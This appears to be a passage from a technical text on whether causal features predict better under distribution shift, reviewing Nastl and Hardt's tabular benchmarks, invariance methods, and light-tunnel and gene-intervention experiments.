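1. It fits an ordinary regression to the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If no candidate is left, it returns the regression.
2. On the second half it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those too far from the average, and repeats this until no more drop out or none are left. It returns the final average in the first case and the last surviving candidate closest to the average in the second.

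The first step protects against a list that contains only bad candidates. With n labelled cases and d features, the procedure's excess risk is at most a constant times the guarantee for ordinary regression, which is about d/n. If one candidate is nearly as good as the best linear predictor for the new hospital and clearly better than the others, the procedure can match that candidate with far fewer labelled cases than regression would need. It still requires somewhat more than d labelled cases, bounded variables, and features that are not too strongly correlated.

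Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching limit for two candidates. If their risks differ by Δ and n is well below 1/Δ, then for every procedure that selects one of them, there is a pair of distributions for which it selects the worse one with at least a fixed probability. Methods that combine the candidates, or do anything else with the data, can still lose at least Δ/8. Unlimited training data do not remove this limit. It is an open question whether the logarithm of the number of candidates is necessary.

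In the example with four features, the risks of the stable blanket and the full set differ by Δ = |1/6 − t²/9|. At t = 3, Δ is 0.83 and 1/Δ is close to 1, so the main constraint is the procedure's minimum sample size. At t = 1.2, Δ is 0.007, and telling the two sets apart would take on the order of 150 labelled patients, but choosing the wrong one would raise the risk by only 0.007. A hospital with few labelled cases can therefore detect the large shifts, for which the choice of features matters most.

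## Tests of causal features on real data

Whether a hospital should ignore the blood reading depends on how much instruments differ between hospitals, which is an empirical question. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The features they had classed as causes of Y never predicted better in a new environment than all features together.

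### Sixteen prediction tasks

All the tasks are classification problems with interpretable features, such as age, education and habits. Most come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. Each task has one held-out test environment, such as a region or a group of people. The last three columns give the number of features of each kind.

| What the model predicts | What separates the environments | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
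|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index (test: overweight or obese people) | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Unemployment | Education (test: no high school diploma) | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a US presidential election | Region (test: the South) | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance (test: Medicare patients) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Sepsis | Length of stay in intensive care | 40 | 39 | 5 |
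| Correct answers in an online learning tool | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects Y and it is hard to argue that Y affects it. The arguably causal features also include those that affect Y but may depend on it, and those that plausibly affect Y. In five tasks they also identified effect features, for which the influence almost certainly runs only from Y to the feature.

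In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. The effect features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and strokes. Health insurance is also an effect feature, since the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and tried 50 settings of each. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training environments, so the new environment did not affect the tuning. The main comparison involved about 42,000 trained models.

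### Accuracy in old and new environments

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features give the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environment, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| The arguably causal features are at least as accurate as the causal ones in both, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features often do little more than predict the majority class | 7 of 16 |
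| Accuracy falls significantly less with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| The fall is indistinguishable between all features and arguably causal ones | 15 of 16 |
| Adding effect features to the causal or arguably causal ones improves accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |

"Up to error bars" means that some of these comparisons may be ties, so the first row shows only that the full feature set never clearly lost in the 16 comparisons.

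The fall in accuracy between environments is the more surprising result, because causal features are supposed to be stable. Their accuracy fell less than that of the full set in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and there the model using them always predicted the majority class. The accuracy of such a model equals the share of the majority class, so it changes only when that share does. The findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight and so removes the advantage of predicting the majority.

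### Methods that search for invariance

Eight tasks had enough training environments to try IRM and four related methods. None of the five did better in any task than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. In three of the eight tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models trained on the hand-sorted causal sets. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have learned something similar to those sets, or may just predict poorly.

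ICP identified causes in only one of the six tasks it was run on, and those causes predicted about as well as the hand-sorted causal features. ICP did better on the yeast data, where the environments came from deliberate gene deletions. By contrast, regions and insurance groups differ in many ways at once, which makes it more likely that no feature set is invariant.

Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer a causal graph from conditional independences. PC selected features as causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and FCI did so in 1. In the diabetes task, both selected high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect of diabetes. None of the feature sets selected by the three algorithms improved on the full set.

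### Why the causal features did not do better

The theory of causal prediction allows several explanations, and more than one may be true of the same task.

The mechanism of Y may have shifted along with the features, and in some tasks this follows almost directly from how the environments were separated. The blood pressure models were trained on people who were not overweight and tested on people who were. Nastl and Hardt list obesity as an influence on blood pressure, but their strict causal set contains only age, sex, race, former smoking and diabetes. Two people with the same values for all five can still differ in risk because one is overweight, so P(Y | causal features) probably differs between the environments. Similarly, education affects a person's chance of finding work in ways that age, birthplace and disability cannot account for.

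Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists would not find this surprising. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. If the effect of a cause varies this much between places, a predictor that uses only causes has no special protection against a shift from one place to another.

The fall in accuracy is not enough to determine how often P(Y | causal features) changed, because accuracy can also fall when this distribution stays fixed. A direct test would compare the distribution across environments. ICP is one of the few methods that attempt this, but an empty output is not enough to conclude that the mechanism of Y shifted.

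There is better evidence that the causal sets lacked important causes. They were often tiny (5 of 7,491 features for death in hospital), and models using them often predicted little more than the majority class. Using the arguably causal features instead removed most of the disadvantage in stability. Those features may also include some effects of Y. In several tasks they are almost the full set (39 of 40 features for sepsis), so the close match between the two sets' results is less informative there.

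A third possibility is that the mechanisms of the effect features hardly changed. In the five tasks with known effect features, adding these features always helped prediction in the new environment, which supports this explanation. Nastl and Hardt found this astounding, because the effect features alone predicted no better than a constant in training and did extremely badly in the new environment in two tasks.

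An effect feature can be unreliable as the only predictor and still be useful alongside the causes, provided that the mechanism that produces it is stable. In the two-feature example, more varied exposure changes the best coefficient for the blood reading when it is used alone, but not when exposure is also a predictor.

The improvement does not prove that the effect mechanisms were completely stable. The average of exposure and reading still predicted well when the instrument became moderately noisier, and in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features predicted better only under a strong shift. Their results on real data therefore do not contradict the theorem that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error, because the theorem concerns a class of environments with arbitrarily large changes. The results do suggest that this class poorly describes the differences between regions,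 schools or groups of patients in these data.

Features with no clear causal link to Y helped too. Removing the survey year or a person's state of residence significantly lowered accuracy in some new environments, probably because both carry information about economic conditions.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a more general reason for the success of the full set. If the environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the classifier with the fewest errors in one environment also has the fewest in the others. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features, which is covariate shift for the full feature set, but it can fail if they depend on Y. For example, at a disease prevalence of 5%, a positive result on the diagnostic test from earlier means a 32% chance of disease, so the best classifier labels everyone as healthy. At a prevalence of 50%, the best classifier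 labels everyone with a positive result as sick.

The last explanation is that the researchers put features in the wrong groups. To check this, they removed each causal feature in turn and added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random feature sets in each of 14 tasks. Outside the learning-tool task, no smaller set beat the full one. These checks make a single mistake an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out several. The income task, for example, has 23 features and about 8 million possible sets, so few random draws would resemble the true parents of Y.

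In the learning-tool task, models became more accurate at new schools when they ignored which skill a question tested. This exception does not favor causal features either, because the skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly. The distribution of skills differs greatly between schools, so new schools may have tested skills that were rare in training. The model would then have had few examples of those skills to learn from, even if the mechanism of Y was unchanged. Nastl and Hardt leave open why ignoring the skill helped.

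### Whether benchmarks contain the right shifts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already found results favoring pooled training on image benchmarks when they compared nine algorithms on seven data sets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since the rule can determine which method looks best.

Invariant features can have an advantage on a benchmark only if the other features fail on it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this by adding a third training environment to Colored MNIST. When color matches the label in 70% of cases in that environment, the worst accuracy across environments remains far below the typical one, but when it matches in only 20%, accuracy is similar in all environments.

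The difference comes from how often color matches the label in training. When the match rates are 90%, 80% and 70%, color is right 80% of the time on average and shape only 75%, so a pooled classifier should follow color when the two disagree. It is then right only about 10% of the time in the test environment, where the relation between color and label is reversed. When the rates are 90%, 80% and 20%, color averages 63%, and the classifier should follow shape. The test environment is the same in both cases, so whether pooled training does badly on this benchmark depends on the third training environment.

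Nastl and Hardt draw a similar conclusion about their own data. They write that showing the value of causal methods probably requires other benchmarks, and that advocates of the methods should provide these benchmarks. They mention promising results on images of wild animals and describe two medical cases.

One model predicted deaths from pneumonia to help decide which patients could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment that they would not get at home lowered their mortality. Limiting the model to causes would not have been enough to prevent this error, because asthma does influence survival, partly through the treatment it triggers. The model also had to account for treatment.

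The other case concerns intensive care records from 2001 and 2002. Models trained on the raw records became much less accurate in 2008, when a new information system changed how the hospital recorded its measurements. Models stayed fairly accurate when experts had first grouped measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt say that this may count as support for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relations. But a grouped measurement can still be an effect of the illness. The example shows more clearly that a change in measurement can make a predictor less accurate, and that careful preparation of the features can limit the loss.

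Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why pooled training often performs best on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even the right invariant features may predict poorly in the particular environment where they are used. Testing these reasons separately requires data with known interventions.

### Known interventions in a light tunnel

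The light tunnel, the tabletop device also used to test environment-label separation, provides such data. In one experiment, Kostin and colleagues predicted a light sensor's reading from eight other variables. They left out the polarizer angles and other variables, which then acted as hidden common causes. They trained models on 10,000 cases from each of three environments, one with normal operation and two with interventions on variables outside these nine. They created the deployment environment with another intervention, which produced a strong shift.

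Pooled regression had the largest average error there, followed by anchor regression and then by a regression on ICP's output. This ranking matches the theory for a strong shift. Kostin and colleagues' procedure, which uses a few labelled cases to choose among the sets that ICP accepted, also had a low error. The experiment covers only one Y and one deployment intervention, so it shows that using invariant features can reduce prediction error in a physical system with hidden causes. It does not show how often hospitals or schools undergo changes this large.

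A second experiment used camera images from the tunnel to predict the brightness of the lamp. The training environments were normal operation, a changed aperture and a changed shutter speed. Kostin and colleagues fitted linear models to 512 image features from CLIP, a pretrained network. Pooled training, IRM and a method that minimizes the error in the worst training group gave very similar models, and all had high errors at deployment. The first of their two reasons is that the training environments were too similar for such a flexible set of features.

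Berarducci and colleagues used the light tunnel to test whether causal regularization recovers causes. Y was the infrared light at one sensor, which has five direct causes among 17 features. They took 53 environments with 1,000 cases each and treated all 1,378 pairs as separate experiments. In 521 pairs, cross-validation chose γ = 0, which makes the method identical to pooled regression. The averages for the other 857 pairs were:

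| | Pooled regression | Causal regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true causes found | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Share of other features correctly excluded | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Share of selected features that are causes | 0.440 | 0.475 |

Causal regularization and pooled regression both found about 3.2 of the five causes, but causal regularization wrongly selected about 3.8 of the 12 other features, compared with 4.3 for pooled regression. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for the improvement in excluding features. This overstates the evidence because each environment appears in up to 52 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

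The infrared reading has no effects in the tunnel's causal graph, so pooled regression can capture much of the causal structure without using invariance, as Berarducci and colleagues explain. The experiment does not test cases where causal and anticausal features compete, and it measures feature selection, not prediction in a new environment.

### Gene interventions in human cells

Both groups also used measurements from RPE1, a human retinal cell line, in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. Each group took ten highly active genes and predicted the activity of one from that of the other nine.

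Kostin and colleagues trained on unmodified cells and three randomly chosen interventions, leaving out the intervention on Y itself. For deployment they picked the environment with the largest shift. ICP accepted no feature set, even when they ran it on fewer environments, so excluding the intervention on Y was not enough to make any set pass the test. They attribute this to the many unobserved genes and possibly to nonlinear relations. Their procedure then had to choose among all 512 feature sets using 5 to 60 labelled cases. The experiment therefore tests how well a few labels can guide that choice, but doesn't show whether causes predict better than effects.

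Berarducci and colleagues compared causal regularization with pooled regression in many more new environments. They trained on 11,485 unmodified cells and 1,120 cells with interventions on four of the nine predictor genes, then measured the errors under 417 other interventions.

| Training cells | γ chosen by cross-validation | Pooled regression has the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| 11,485 and 1,120 | 1.93 | 75.3% of new environments |
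| 100 and 100 | 0.28 | 22.8% of new environments |

With all the training cells, most differences were small. Pooled regression was slightly better in the typical environment, but causal regularization was much better in a few. By an approximate classification, 121 of the new environments lay within the range that the worst-case bound covers at γ = 0, and 77 more lay within the range it covers at γ = 1.93. The bound gives no guarantee for the remaining 219 environments, which are more than half of the total.

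With 100 cells per training environment, the ranking reversed, and causal regularization avoided some of the largest errors. Berarducci and colleagues explain that pooled regression has more sampling error in small samples, which moderate regularization can reduce. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from reduced sampling error and is unrelated to causes. A comparison with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without using differences between environments, would help separate the two effects.

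The 417 results in each row also come from the same two fitted predictors, so an unusual sample of 100 cells could skew all of them in the same direction. Repeating the sampling many times, and with other genes as Y, would show how much of the reversal is due to sample size.
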